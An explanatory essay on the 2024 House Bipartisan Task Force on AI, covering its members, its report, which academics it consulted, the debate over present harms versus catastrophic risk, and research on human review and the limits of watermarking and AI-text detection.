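# Academic input to the 2024 House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence

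## The task force and its report

The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 24 members of the US House of Representatives who spent most of 2024 considering what Congress should do about AI. They heard from outside experts, including university researchers, and published a long report of findings and recommendations on 17 December 2024. University researchers disagreed that year about much of what the members had to decide. Some feared that the most capable AI systems might one day cause a disaster, while others thought this fear drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. They also disagreed about whether companies should be free to publish their models for anyone to run. Many wanted public money so that universities could study such systems at all. The task force had to consider these arguments and write a report that both parties could accept.

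### Membership and powers

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic minority leader, announced the task force on 20 February 2024. Each appointed twelve members. According to the announcement (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024), the task force would explore how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI innovation while considering "guardrails that may be appropriate" against current and emerging threats. Johnson repeated this order of priority in interviews, with innovation as the goal and guardrails as something to consider.

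Johnson and Jeffries split the task force's seats evenly between the parties, so neither side could outvote the other. A majority party normally gives itself more seats on a committee, and Republicans held the House in 2024.

| Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (California), chair | Ted Lieu (California), co-chair |
| Darrell Issa (California) | Anna Eshoo (California) |
| French Hill (Arkansas) | Yvette Clarke (New York) |
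| Michael Cloud (Texas) | Bill Foster (Illinois) |
| Neal Dunn (Florida) | Suzanne Bonamici (Oregon) |
| Ben Cline (Virginia) | Ami Bera (California) |
| Kat Cammack (Florida) | Don Beyer (Virginia) |
| Scott Franklin (Florida) | Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (New York) |
| Michelle Steel (California) | Haley Stevens (Michigan) |
| Eric Burlison (Missouri) | Sara Jacobs (California) |
| Laurel Lee (Florida) | Valerie Foushee (North Carolina) |
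| Rich McCormick (Georgia) | Brittany Pettersen (Colorado) |

Seven of the 24 members, including both chairs, came from California, where most leading American AI companies are headquartered. *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024), by the law firm DLA Piper, says the members together sat on 20 House committees.

That spread of committees mattered because a task force cannot make law. House bills go to standing committees, permanent bodies that each cover a subject such as energy or the armed forces. These committees can amend a bill, decline to act on it or send it on for a vote, and they can compel witnesses to testify. The AI task force had none of these powers and could only advise. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* explained at the launch that it would produce a report and write no legislation. Its members could still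 introduce bills individually, like any other member of the House.

Obernolte wanted the advice to be concrete. In March 2024, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported a speech in which he said he wanted a regulatory framework "that then we can hang various pieces of legislation on". He said the task force's purpose was not education, since the House already had an AI caucus. The founding announcement had also promised "bipartisan policy proposals". The finished report is somewhat less concrete than that, as it endorses no specific bill, which DLA Piper noted.

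### How the members worked

The task force held its first meeting in Johnson's office. Obernolte described it afterwards in Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*. Members raised deepfakes in elections, unfair bias and intellectual property, and discussed two forms that federal regulation might take. One was a broad licensing scheme, which is how Obernolte characterised European law. The other was to give more power to the agencies that already regulate particular industries. The report's approach later centred on those agencies.

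Obernolte planned to sort the members' concerns into a handful of broad subjects and hold a hearing or two on each. The task force convened single-topic panels where invited experts talked with the members, and it held roundtables with chief executives and experts. The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025), an account of an event at which two of the members spoke, reports that the task force met 25 times in 2024.

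The first meeting was closed to the public, and Obernolte expected some later meetings to be closed too. He told Fox News that he wanted members to feel comfortable asking "questions that might expose a little bit of hesitancy or ignorance". As of March, he planned to hold more formal public sessions with witnesses afterwards, but it is unclear how many of the later meetings, if any, the public could watch.

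A legislator who does not know what a neural network is will learn more in a private meeting without cameras, but this privacy leaves outsiders with a thin record. The report has an appendix of events that names experts and the panels they joined, but none of its six appendices is a collection of transcripts or written statements. A reader can therefore learn that a particular professor met the task force on a particular subject, but not what the professor said. The best substitutes are the researchers' own publications and the report's footnotes, which identify works the drafters cited.

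Some written evidence went to individual members instead of the task force. Ami Bera, a physician, issued his own request for information on AI in health care, and the Bipartisan Policy Center (2024), a Washington think tank, replied in May with a letter to his office. The letter may have shaped what Bera argued for in meetings, but it was not a submission to the task force and should not count as one of its sources.

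The members developed the report in consultation with the "committees of jurisdiction", the standing committees responsible for each subject, so those committees had an early say in advice they would later receive. Staff did much of the work. In the press release that accompanied publication, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024), Lieu thanked them for "running the Task Force and creating our report". Lieu also described the result as a search for consensus among people with a wide range of political views.

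The need for consensus shaped the report. On federal preemption, in which a national law would override state AI laws, the task force described several ways Congress could act and then recommended a study. It chose not to propose legislation on intellectual property, partly because courts were still hearing the main cases. Where the report is silent or vague, it is rarely clear from the text alone whether the members doubted the evidence or the twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats could not agree.

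### What the report contains

The report has 273 pages and 15 chapters. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) discuss each chapter in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*. Five chapters cover parts of the economy: farming, health care, finance, small business, and energy and data centers. Three cover government: agencies' use of AI, national security, and the preemption of state law. Privacy, civil rights and liberties, intellectual property, and the authenticity of online content each have a chapter. The other three cover research and standards, schools and the workforce, and open and closed systems. The report's appendices list the task force's members and events, describe existing government policies and AI technology, discuss the difficulty of defining AI, and name areas for future exploration.

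The report has no chapter on the safety of the most advanced models. The members covered the gravest dangers in other chapters, mainly those on national security and on open and closed systems. Agriculture does have its own chapter. The difference follows from how the task force organised its work, since the House has a committee for agriculture but none for advanced AI.

The chapters contain 66 key findings. The number of recommendations is 89 in the introduction but 85 in the chairs' letter, and the items in the overview list also total 85. Commentators have repeated both figures.

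The report sets out seven principles before its chapters. Under them, Congress should identify whether an AI issue is new, promote innovation, protect people against AI's risks and harms, have government use AI responsibly, regulate by sector, proceed incrementally, and keep humans at the centre of policy. The principles on novelty, sectors and incremental action limit Congress's options more than those on innovation and protection from harm, to which few people would object.

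Under the test of novelty, lawmakers should ask before drafting a law whether AI has created a new problem, substantially changed an old one, or left it much as it was, in which case existing law may already cover it. Obernolte gave an example at the press conference, as DLA Piper reported. He said that theft by computer is already a crime, so Congress should help the police enforce that law and need not write another for thefts that involve AI. "In America, we believe in regulating outcomes, not tools," he said. The test is a sensible guard against duplicate statutes, but it is harder to apply when AI makes an existing offence far easier to commit, because lawmakers must then judge how large a change in scale amounts to a new problem.

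Regulating by sector means leaving AI to the agencies that already supervise each field. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that contain AI and, by Obernolte's account, had cleared nearly 1,000 uses of AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration handles self-driving cars, and the Federal Aviation Administration handles aircraft. According to The Ripon Society, Obernolte argued for this approach on the grounds that risk depends on context. A flaw that is unacceptable in a medical device might be harmless in a video game, and the agency that knows the field can best judge which it is. He conceded that the agencies may need more money, more technical staff and common standards for evaluating AI.

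Obernolte contrasted this with the approach of the European Union, which he thinks is wrong. His example does not quite capture the real difference, because the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also regulates AI by use, with heavy duties for AI in medical devices and very few for video games. But the Act covers all sectors in one statute, and it also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models, however their customers use them. A purely sectoral system has no obvious counterpart to those duties, since the same model may serve a hospital, a bank and a game studio, and each regulator oversees only its own sector.

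Bera raised a different problem at the Ripon event. An algorithm may have changed considerably a year after regulators approve it, and a tool that a health system tested on patients in San Francisco may not work in a small rural hospital in Alabama. In the healthcare chapter, the task force addressed part of this problem by advising Congress to explore whether the FDA needs new legal powers to evaluate AI tools after they reach the market.

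The members favoured an incremental approach, in which Congress would pass narrow measures and revisit them as evidence came in. They advised against one grand AI law because they thought the technology changes too fast for anyone to get such a law right. But several of them, including Obernolte, singled out non-consensual intimate imagery, such as faked nude pictures of real people, for quick action. The chapters on synthetic content and open systems take a similarly cautious approach and recommend concentrating on demonstrable harms. In the press release, Lieu said "we don't know what we don't know" and called the report "only the first step".

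A bipartisan Senate working group had published its own AI policy roadmap in May 2024, which critics said made few specific demands. Kudrin and colleagues judged that the House report went further, but doubted whether it would shape legislation under an incoming administration that wanted only light regulation. Baker McKenzie's *Bipartisan House Task Force on AI releases report with AI innovation principles* describes the House report as a tool for future lawmakers, not the final word.

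The task force's work ended when it delivered its report. Both chairs had presented the report as a starting point, and Obernolte wanted a select committee, a special House committee with members from several others, to get legislation moving. In a February 2025 interview, Axios' *What we're hearing Obernolte on AI approps and more* (2025), he admitted to "some pushback" from existing committees, which suspected him of wanting to take over their jurisdiction. The task force had just discovered how many committees AI touches, so he wanted a single body to coordinate them, but the number of committees also meant that many chairs had jurisdiction to defend.

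### Terms in the debate

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in 2023, but it has since fallen far behind. A rule for "frontier models" therefore applies to different systems each year unless it uses a fixed threshold.

Anyone may download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour, and whoever has them can run the model without the developer's permission. The developer cannot take the weights back once others have copied them. People often call such models "open source", but a company can publish the weights without releasing the training data.

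Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass casualties or an irreversible loss of human control. A standard example is a model that helps a small group make and release a dangerous virus. The abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) covers dangers of this type.

Present harms are the damage AI already does through discrimination, invasions of privacy, fraud and abusive synthetic images. For example, students may share a faked nude picture of a teenage classmate. The two categories can overlap, since a single open-weight image model or chatbot may be a source of both. But the people who study them have often worked in separate fields and competed for lawmakers' attention.

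Marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing tools make possible. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, but a few minutes of web search would turn up the same explanation, the chatbot adds almost no risk. If it can also work out why a user's first attempt failed, which a search engine does badly, it adds some risk, and a regulator would need to know how much. The amount depends on which existing tool is used for comparison. An open-weight model may seem dangerous compared with a search engine but unremarkable compared with a closed chatbot that will answer the same questions.

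## Who was consulted, and how many came from universities

The task force named 58 outside participants in the events appendix of its report (Appendix II), and nine of them (16%) held university posts. The percentage is uncertain because the list omits many people the members say they consulted, and because a few people on it are hard to classify.

### An incomplete list

The members say in the report that they consulted over one hundred experts, and they promise a full list. A list of 58 names leaves out at least 43 of them. *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), from the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computer science departments and industrial laboratories, quotes the members' description of these experts as "business leaders, government officials, technical experts, academics, and legal scholars".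 The description confirms that academics took part but doesn't include how many.

Part of the gap may come from meetings with no recorded guests. Appendix II has 16 headings, some of which cover several meetings, while The Ripon Society put the year's total at 25. The members may have met alone at times, or heard from guests whose names nobody recorded. The larger count of experts may also include some who talked only with staff or sent written advice.

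The task force's consultation may include people who spoke to other committees. On 18 September 2024, Vikram Adve, a computer science professor at the University of Illinois, joined a roundtable on AI in farming before the House Committee on Agriculture. *CS professor Vikram Adve speaks on AI in agriculture before Congress* (Adams, 2024) reports that the committee chairman's staff organised the event. It does not connect the roundtable with the task force, so Adve does not belong in the count. But the task force's members worked on their report with the standing committees, and they could have treated such a roundtable as part of their own consultation.

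If the members consulted 101 people, 43 of those experts are unnamed. The true share from universities would then be about 9% if none of the 43 worked at a university, and about half if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the 16% describes only the people whom the task force chose to name, and there is no good reason to assume that the others were a similar mix.

### The nine university participants

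| Participant | University | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Soheil Feizi | Maryland | Computer science: the reliability of AI models and the detection of AI-generated text and images |
| Sorelle Friedler | Haverford College | Computer science: fairness in automated decisions |
| Woodrow Hartzog | Boston University | Law: privacy and the design of technology |
| Simon Johnson | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Economics: the effects of technology on jobs and wages |
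| Bradley Malin | Vanderbilt | Biomedical informatics: the privacy of medical data |
| Sara Murray | California, San Francisco | Medicine: the use of AI in a hospital system |
| Jennifer Rothman | Pennsylvania | Law: intellectual property and rights over one's name, face and voice |
| Max Tegmark | MIT | Physics and AI: the inner workings of neural networks, and the risks of advanced AI |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown | Policy: AI and national security |

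Most of the nine worked on problems that AI was already causing or was about to cause in a particular area of life. Friedler had served in the White House science office, where she helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a non-binding statement of the protections people should have from automated systems. Rothman is an authority on the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control how others use their identity, which matters more now that software can copy a voice. She also led a study of the subject for the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, according to Lawfare's *Jennifer E. Rothman*. Johnson co-directs an MIT initiative on the future of work and shared the Nobel prize in economics in October 2024, while the task force was still at work.

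Only Tegmark and Toner were known mainly for work on the most capable AI systems and their possible dangers. They are also the two whose status as academics is most debatable.

### Who counts as an academic

Tegmark is a physics professor who moved into AI research, so he counts as an academic by job title. But he is better known in Washington as the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In March 2023 the institute organised an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Without a transcript, nobody can say whether he spoke to members mainly as a researcher or as the head of an advocacy group.

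Toner works at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre that writes mainly for government officials, and is not a professor. In later testimony to a House subcommittee, which CSET published, she said she had spent six years there on AI and national security policy and had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She was one of the directors who voted in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, who returned within days. Her board experience may well have been more useful to the members than a professorship, since few professors have inside knowledge of a frontier company. But it is not academic experience, and someone assessing how far the task force listened to university research might reasonably leave her out.

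Appendix II does not list Murray as a professor, so a count of listed professors excludes her as well as Toner. But UC Health, the University of California's health division, describes Murray as both chief health AI officer at the San Francisco hospital system and an associate professor of clinical medicine. The drafters evidently listed only one of her several jobs. Others among the 49 participants may also be professors whom the appendix lists only with a company, a think tank or an agency.

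A broader definition of "academic" would include two scientists from the national laboratories. Universities manage several of these federal research centres for the government, and the laboratories' scientists publish in the same journals as professors.

| Definition | People | Share of the 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed professors only | 7 | 12% |
| Listed professors and Murray | 8 | 14% |
| Everyone with a university post | 9 | 16% |
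| The same, with the two national-laboratory scientists | 11 | 19% |

By each of these definitions, at least four in five of the named participants came from outside universities. The choice of definition matters more for the balance of views. Excluding both Tegmark, because he runs an advocacy group, and Toner, because she does policy work, would also leave seven people, none of them known mainly for warning about frontier models. The university participants who might have pressed the members about catastrophic risk were therefore the same people who would not count as academics under a strict definition.

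A low share of academics is not a fault in itself. Members who want to know how a hospital buys software or an agency enforces a rule should ask the people who do it. Professors are most useful on questions where the companies that build a technology have a stake in the answer, such as how dangerous their products are. Some professors take money from those companies, but they can usually disagree with them in public without losing their jobs.

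### What the members heard

None of the nine appears to have published an account of what they told the task force, and no university news page seems to report it either. This is a little surprising, because universities often publicize their staff's appearances in Congress. Illinois had an article about Adve online within five days of the roundtable. The guests may not have felt free to describe the meeting because it was private.

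Several of the nine spoke on the record elsewhere. On 2 February 2024, Rothman (2024) testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee about AI and people's rights over their own likenesses and voices. The subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa, joined the task force 18 days later, so at least one member already knew her views. In testimony prepared that month for the Senate Armed Services Committee, Johnson (2024) warned of "stranded expertise", meaning skills that once earned a good wage but that the market no longer values highly. He also briefed House and Senate staff on 23 April at an event hosted by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, *Center for AI Policy Briefing*, 2024).

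Other testimony came after the task force had finished. Toner's statement to the House subcommittee discusses models such as Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, which were not yet public when the task force was meeting. In September 2025 the law professor Neil Richards spoke to the same subcommittee at a hearing on whether the country should have a single AI policy. He based his statement on research with Hartzog and another colleague but testified only on his own behalf (Richards, 2025).

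All of this is fair evidence of what these scholars believed, but weaker evidence of what they told the task force, where they had less time and had to answer the members' questions. The later statements are the weakest evidence because their writers could draw on events that nobody knew about in 2024.

There is better evidence for two of the panels, but it comes from think tanks. On 28 June 2024 the task force held a meeting on "privacy, transparency, and identity". The panel included Friedler, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute (a libertarian think tank), and Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute (which promotes free markets and limited government). Huddleston and Pugh submitted written statements, which their employers put online.

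Speaking to the members, Pugh (2024) asked for a national privacy law that would replace state laws. Pugh wanted the law to protect consumers' rights and show people how companies use their data, but not to address AI itself, and to be simple enough for small firms to follow. Pugh also asked for more effort, including the use of AI, to protect data from theft. R Street had run a nine-month working group on AI and cybersecurity, Pugh said, with 15 members from universities, companies, civil society and Congress. The office of Obernolte, the task force's chairman, had already taken part in that group.

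Huddleston (2024) was warier of regulation and criticised data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect only the data it needs. Huddleston argued that this may be good practice on the internet but can do damage in AI, because a model that learns from more people, and more varied ones, may be more accurate and less biased. A medical model might even need sensitive data to work well for everyone. The statement supports this argument with a passage from Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego. Academic work could thus reach the members through a non-academic, and a count of academic participants would not include it.

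Huddleston also opposed laws that would force companies to disclose how their AI uses data, which might expose trade secrets and tire consumers with more notices like the cookie notices on websites. Pugh, by contrast, had asked for transparency about personal data. But both wanted one federal law in place of many state laws and worried that it could hinder innovation.

Friedler probably disagreed with much of this. The *Blueprint* she helped write says designers should collect only the data they strictly need and should tell people when an automated system is in use. But no record shows how she answered the other two, or whether the members asked her to. The surviving papers from this meeting all come from free-market organisations, so relying on them would give a lopsided idea of the discussion.

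The panel on the preemption of state AI laws left a similar record. Hartzog and Jim Harper of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, were both on it. In *AI Regulation, Preemption, and Democracy*, Harper (2024) described the problem as a choice between a better democracy and a more efficient market. State governments are closer to their voters, but 50 sets of rules burden firms that sell nationwide.

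Harper had opposed a federal takeover of privacy law but leaned towards one for AI, because in Harper's view legislatures should regulate a technology's bad outcomes rather than the technology itself. State common law, the rules judges have developed on contracts, injuries and property, already makes people pay for harm they do "with cool tech like AI or with an old lawnmower". Obernolte drew much the same distinction at the press conference in December, but the idea is common among opponents of new regulation, so he may not have got it from Harper. Harper was undecided about a federal takeover of AI law and told the members, "Hello from the mushy middle." The post does not mention Hartzog or report what anyone else said.

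### Panels without professors

Professors were missing from several of the discussions that mattered most for frontier models.

| Panel | Listed professors | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, transparency and identity | At least one | Friedler, with speakers from Cato and R Street among others |
| Preemption of state law | At least one | Hartzog, with a speaker from the American Enterprise Institute among others |
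| Open and closed models | None | Toner, with Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face among others |
| Standards | None | Two government officials |
| National security | None | Two government departments |
| Research funding | No such panel | Nobody |

The choice of panelists on open models is the hardest to understand. Academics were actively debating in 2024 whether companies should publish their models' weights, so there were plenty of professors to invite. That July, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) brought together 18 authors to look for common ground on the question. Toner and Solaiman were among them, but so were Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. The task force's panel did have some range. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in openness because it hosts open models for others to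 download, while Toner had spent years on the security side of AI policy. But the panel included no one whose main job was academic research on the question.

The members heard about standards only from two government officials, who were unlikely to give them a full picture of the debate over AI testing. A standard for testing AI is only as good as the tests, and in 2024 researchers were still arguing about whether the existing tests of dangerous abilities measured anything useful. Officials who write technical standards do know a great deal about them, and a panel on how agencies work may not need anyone else.

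The national security panel heard only from officials of two government departments. This is partly excusable because officials can discuss threats that most professors aren't cleared to hear about. But much of the research on whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon was public, and academics had done some of it.

No professor sat on the panels on national security or open systems, and the only university participant on either was a policy researcher. This matters because the report deals with catastrophic risk mainly in its chapters on those two subjects. The members could still have heard about such risks from Tegmark, Toner or people the appendix does not name.

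Research funding had no panel, even though it was the subject in which universities had the most obvious interest. The report still covered university research. The Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities, welcomed the report in *House AI Task Force Report Underscores Importance of University Research*, noting that task force members wanted federal agencies to keep funding university science. Perhaps the members saw no need for a panel on something both parties already supported. A professor could also have raised funding at a meeting on another subject.

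Universities had other ways to ask for money, such as replying to the request for information on health care from Bera (2024). Bera described himself in the request as a member of the task force and said that the answers would help guide both him and Congress. The University of California (2024) replied on 6 May. Much of its letter had little to do with hospitals. The university asked Congress to authorise and fund the National AI Research Resource, a programme to give researchers computing power and data, and thanked Bera for his leadership on the task force. It thus put its case to one of the 24 members seven months before the report came out, but Appendix II does not list it among the institutions that the task force consulted on research.

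## The case for putting present harms first, and what the report did with it

Most of the nine university participants studied harms that AI was already causing. Researchers in their fields had argued for years that lawmakers should address these before more distant harms, because the systems responsible were already in use and the people injured could be identified. The task force accepted most of the facts in this argument but few of the remedies that academics proposed.

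### The academic argument

Raji, Kumar and colleagues made the case in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), which begins with people hurt by faulty software. A program used by Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused Brian Russell of benefit fraud. He went bankrupt, and it took two years to clear his name. A tenant-screening product gave Davone Jackson someone else's arrest record, which kept him out of low-income housing. His family spent almost a year in a motel room. In Detroit, police arrested Robert Williams for a theft because face recognition software had wrongly matched him to the thief.

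Raji and colleagues complained that people who write about the ethics of AI tend to assume that a system works and then ask whether it is right to use it. But many systems don't work. Some attempt the impossible, such as identifying criminals from their faces. Others are badly engineered, or pass their tests and then fail in use, and sometimes the seller has exaggerated what the system can do. Raji and colleagues proposed a fairly conservative remedy, that regulators should treat a broken AI product like any other defective product, under consumer protection and product liability law. The task force's members took a similar view when they advised Congress to check whether existing law already covered a problem.

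Raji and colleagues also thought that critics of AI could make matters worse by exaggerating its power. Someone who warns that a system will soon be terrifyingly capable has accepted the seller's description of it and may never ask whether it works. In March 2023, the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors extended this argument in a reply to the open letter from Tegmark's institute. They wrote that the letter's imagined future machines distracted readers from what companies were doing at the time, including exploiting workers and taking other people's data.

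The best evidence suggests that warnings about AI catastrophe do not distract people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and published the results in 2025. People who read about AI destroying humanity grew more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Legislators could still be different, because a committee that holds hearings on one risk has fewer days left for others.

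Friedler's contribution was about testing. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) examined red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find out what it can be made to do. The month the paper came out, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of such tests. Friedler and colleagues thought red-teaming was useful when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, such as a chatbot revealing a stranger's credit card number, but much less useful for harms that depend on where and how an organisation uses the system. For example, each rejection by a hiring program may look reasonable, and the discrimination may appear only when thousands of applicants are compared. They therefore also wanted audits, impact assessments and a say for the people a system affects.

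Hartzog wanted more than better testing. In testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2023, he called transparency, bias reduction and ethical principles necessary half measures that leave companies free to build whatever they like. He asked for outright bans on the most dangerous uses and for a duty of loyalty, which would forbid a company from using people's data or designing its products against the interests of those who trust it. In his article *Two AI Truths and a Lie* (2024), he predicts that the industry will take all the data it can and that the public will get used to this, and he calls it a lie that this will be for the public's benefit.

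Hartzog and Raji both wanted Congress to act on present harms, but they disagreed about what was wrong. Raji's examples are failures, and an engineer could in principle fix many of them. Hartzog was just as worried about systems that work. A face recognition system that is equally accurate for everyone would have spared Williams his arrest, but it would also be better at tracking people.

### Harms and remedies in the report

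The report discusses present harms at length. It describes wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition and false charges of unemployment fraud, two of the harms Raji and colleagues began with. It also covers sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate pictures, and the use of AI to fake such pictures. But it mostly recommends that people check AI's decisions, that regulators gain more expertise, or that Congress look further into the matter.

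| Chapter | Problems it describes | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights and liberties | Wrongful arrests, false fraud charges, biased decisions | Human review of important decisions; better-equipped regulators; technical standards |
| Privacy | Misuse of personal data, with little recourse for many victims | Privacy laws that apply to all technologies; safer ways to share data |
| Content authenticity | Sextortion, faked intimate images, fraud | A mixture of technical methods; a review of existing laws; action on demonstrable harms |
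| Education and workforce | Shortages of skills, changes to jobs | Training and AI literacy; monitoring of how AI affects labour protections |
| Preemption | Conflicts between state and federal rules | A study |

The privacy chapter differs greatly from Hartzog's position. The members wanted privacy laws to be technology-neutral, while he has called for a ban on face recognition. They also had little reason to expect a privacy law soon. On 27 June 2024, the day before the task force's panel on privacy, the House Energy and Commerce Committee cancelled a scheduled vote on a national privacy bill, and the bill did not advance after that.

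Reactions to the report depended largely on whether readers cared more about its descriptions or its advice. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen of them within three days. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thought the report touched on many harms "while providing few meaningful policy recommendations". Brennan found it "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption", even in fields where nobody had shown that large AI systems were worth having.

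Brennan's complaint fits poorly with the theory that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. The report has several chapters on present harms and none on catastrophe. If anything crowded out the remedies, it was the members' enthusiasm for AI and their reluctance to regulate it, though Brennan blamed the emphasis on national security and energy supply.

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist at the Institute for Advanced Study, was much warmer about the report. Nelson, who had led the White House science office when it produced the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, praised the report for upholding civil rights and "intimate privacy". Nelson said the recommendations offered "a roadmap to meet the moment", given that Congress had mostly failed to act on AI. This judgement is easier to reconcile with Brennan's because Nelson was comparing the report with Congress's earlier record, and almost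 any bipartisan agreement improved on that.

Civil rights groups tended to agree with both. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented Robert Williams, commended the task force for recognising that AI was "harming people right now" and asked for more concrete action. It also welcomed the report's focus on real rather than speculative harms and its caution on deepfakes, presumably because a loosely written law against fakes could also punish satire. Others who replied to Iyer and Hendrix named remedies they found missing. Willmary Escoto of Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted impact assessments before an organisation uses a system, much as Friedler and colleagues did. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for regular testing and a ban on biased AI.

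Yvette Clarke, a task force member who had introduced bills on deepfakes and algorithmic bias, explained the gap in a statement (Office of Rep. Clarke, 2024). She said the report "wasn't geared to detail specific legislative recommendations", which fairly describes the result.

### Would human review have helped Robert Williams?

Human review is the civil rights chapter's most concrete protection, and Williams's case is a good test of it. In October 2018 a thief took several watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan's state police ran a blurry still from the shop's camera through face recognition software, which suggested Williams based on an old driving licence photograph. The state police told Detroit police in writing that this was only a lead, not grounds for an arrest. A detective then put the licence photograph in a set of six and showed the set to a security contractor, who had watched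 the video but had not witnessed the theft. The contractor picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

Several people had checked the software's answer before the arrest, but none of them had any independent evidence. Face recognition software searches for people who look like the suspect, so a witness who is shown its best match next to five other men will quite likely choose the match, whether or not that man is guilty. The witness's choice therefore added little evidence to the software's match.

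Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 and accepted a much more specific rule. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on face recognition or a photo line-up that follows directly from it. They must first find other evidence that links the person to the crime. The task force could have suggested that Congress apply this rule to federal agents or make it a condition of federal grants to local police.

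Research on other systems also gives reason to doubt human review. Ben Green of the University of Michigan, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect. They accept the computer's mistakes and overrule its correct decisions. Green worried that a nominal human check could make things worse, because it lets an agency buy a bad system and blame its errors on the clerk assigned to check it.

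The Michigan unemployment program is the best example in support of the task force's advice. Between 2013 and 2015, the program made many fraud findings without any human involvement. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these and found that 93% were wrong. A clerk with time to read the files would surely have caught many of the errors. But the state also had to reverse many findings its staff had helped make, so human involvement did not guarantee a correct finding.

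### Feizi and the trouble with watermarks

Feizi's research allows a closer comparison, because the members reached a conclusion on the technical question it addresses. A watermark in an AI-made image is a pattern that software can detect but people usually cannot see. In the summer of 2023, several large AI companies promised to develop watermarks so that the public could identify AI-generated material. Feizi's group at Maryland then tested the available methods. "We broke all of them," he told Wired. TRAILS, a research institute at Maryland, also carries the Wired article online as *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*.

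To remove a faint watermark, an attacker adds random noise to the picture and then runs it through a diffusion model, a type of AI that makes images by removing noise. The picture looks much the same afterward, but the watermark, itself a faint pattern, tends to disappear with the noise. Some watermarks change the image more heavily and survive this treatment. For those, the researchers trained their own detector on marked and unmarked images and worked out which small changes would fool it. The same changes often also fooled the real detector.

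The team could also add false watermarks to real photographs, according to the UMD Department of Computer Science's *Watermarks Aren't the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation*. This may be the more worrying result, because if people come to trust watermarks, a politician caught on camera could have one added to the photo and then dismiss the photo as fake.

Feizi and other colleagues had already found a limit on the detection of AI-written text, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). Take a detector's score to be the chance that it rates a random machine-written passage as more machine-like than a random human one. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. Let *d* be the statistical distance between the two kinds of writing, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The paper proves that no detector can score above

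0.5 + *d* − *d*²/2.

If *d* is 0.1, the best possible score is 0.595, which is hardly better than guessing. As models learn to write more like people, *d* shrinks and detection gets harder. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, some of them also at Maryland, replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that detection gets easier with more text. Unless the two kinds of writing are exactly alike, a difference too small to detect in one paragraph may be obvious in fifty. Both results are correct, so a platform with an account's whole history may be able to detect AI writing where a teacher with one short essay cannot.

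In the content authenticity chapter, the members agreed with Feizi on the evidence, finding that no single technical solution exists and that people can remove watermarks. They cited his study indirectly, through the Wired article in note 49. This matters a little because the press coverage was harsher than the paper. A typical headline, from Inquirer Technology, was *AI watermarking art is useless, says study*, while the paper concluded that designing a robust watermark was "challenging but not necessarily impossible".

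Feizi suggested that people might have to get used to living without a reliable way to flag AI images. The task force was less pessimistic and recommended combining several methods, which is closer to what two other professors told Wired in the same article. Hany Farid of Berkeley thought robust watermarking could be "part of the solution" alongside other technologies. Tom Goldstein, Feizi's colleague at Maryland, said it was fine to have a system that catches only some fakes. Goldstein had an interest in the matter, since he helped design one of the watermarks that Feizi's team attacked. But he has a point, because most people who post a faked picture are not computer scientists and will not bother to remove the mark.

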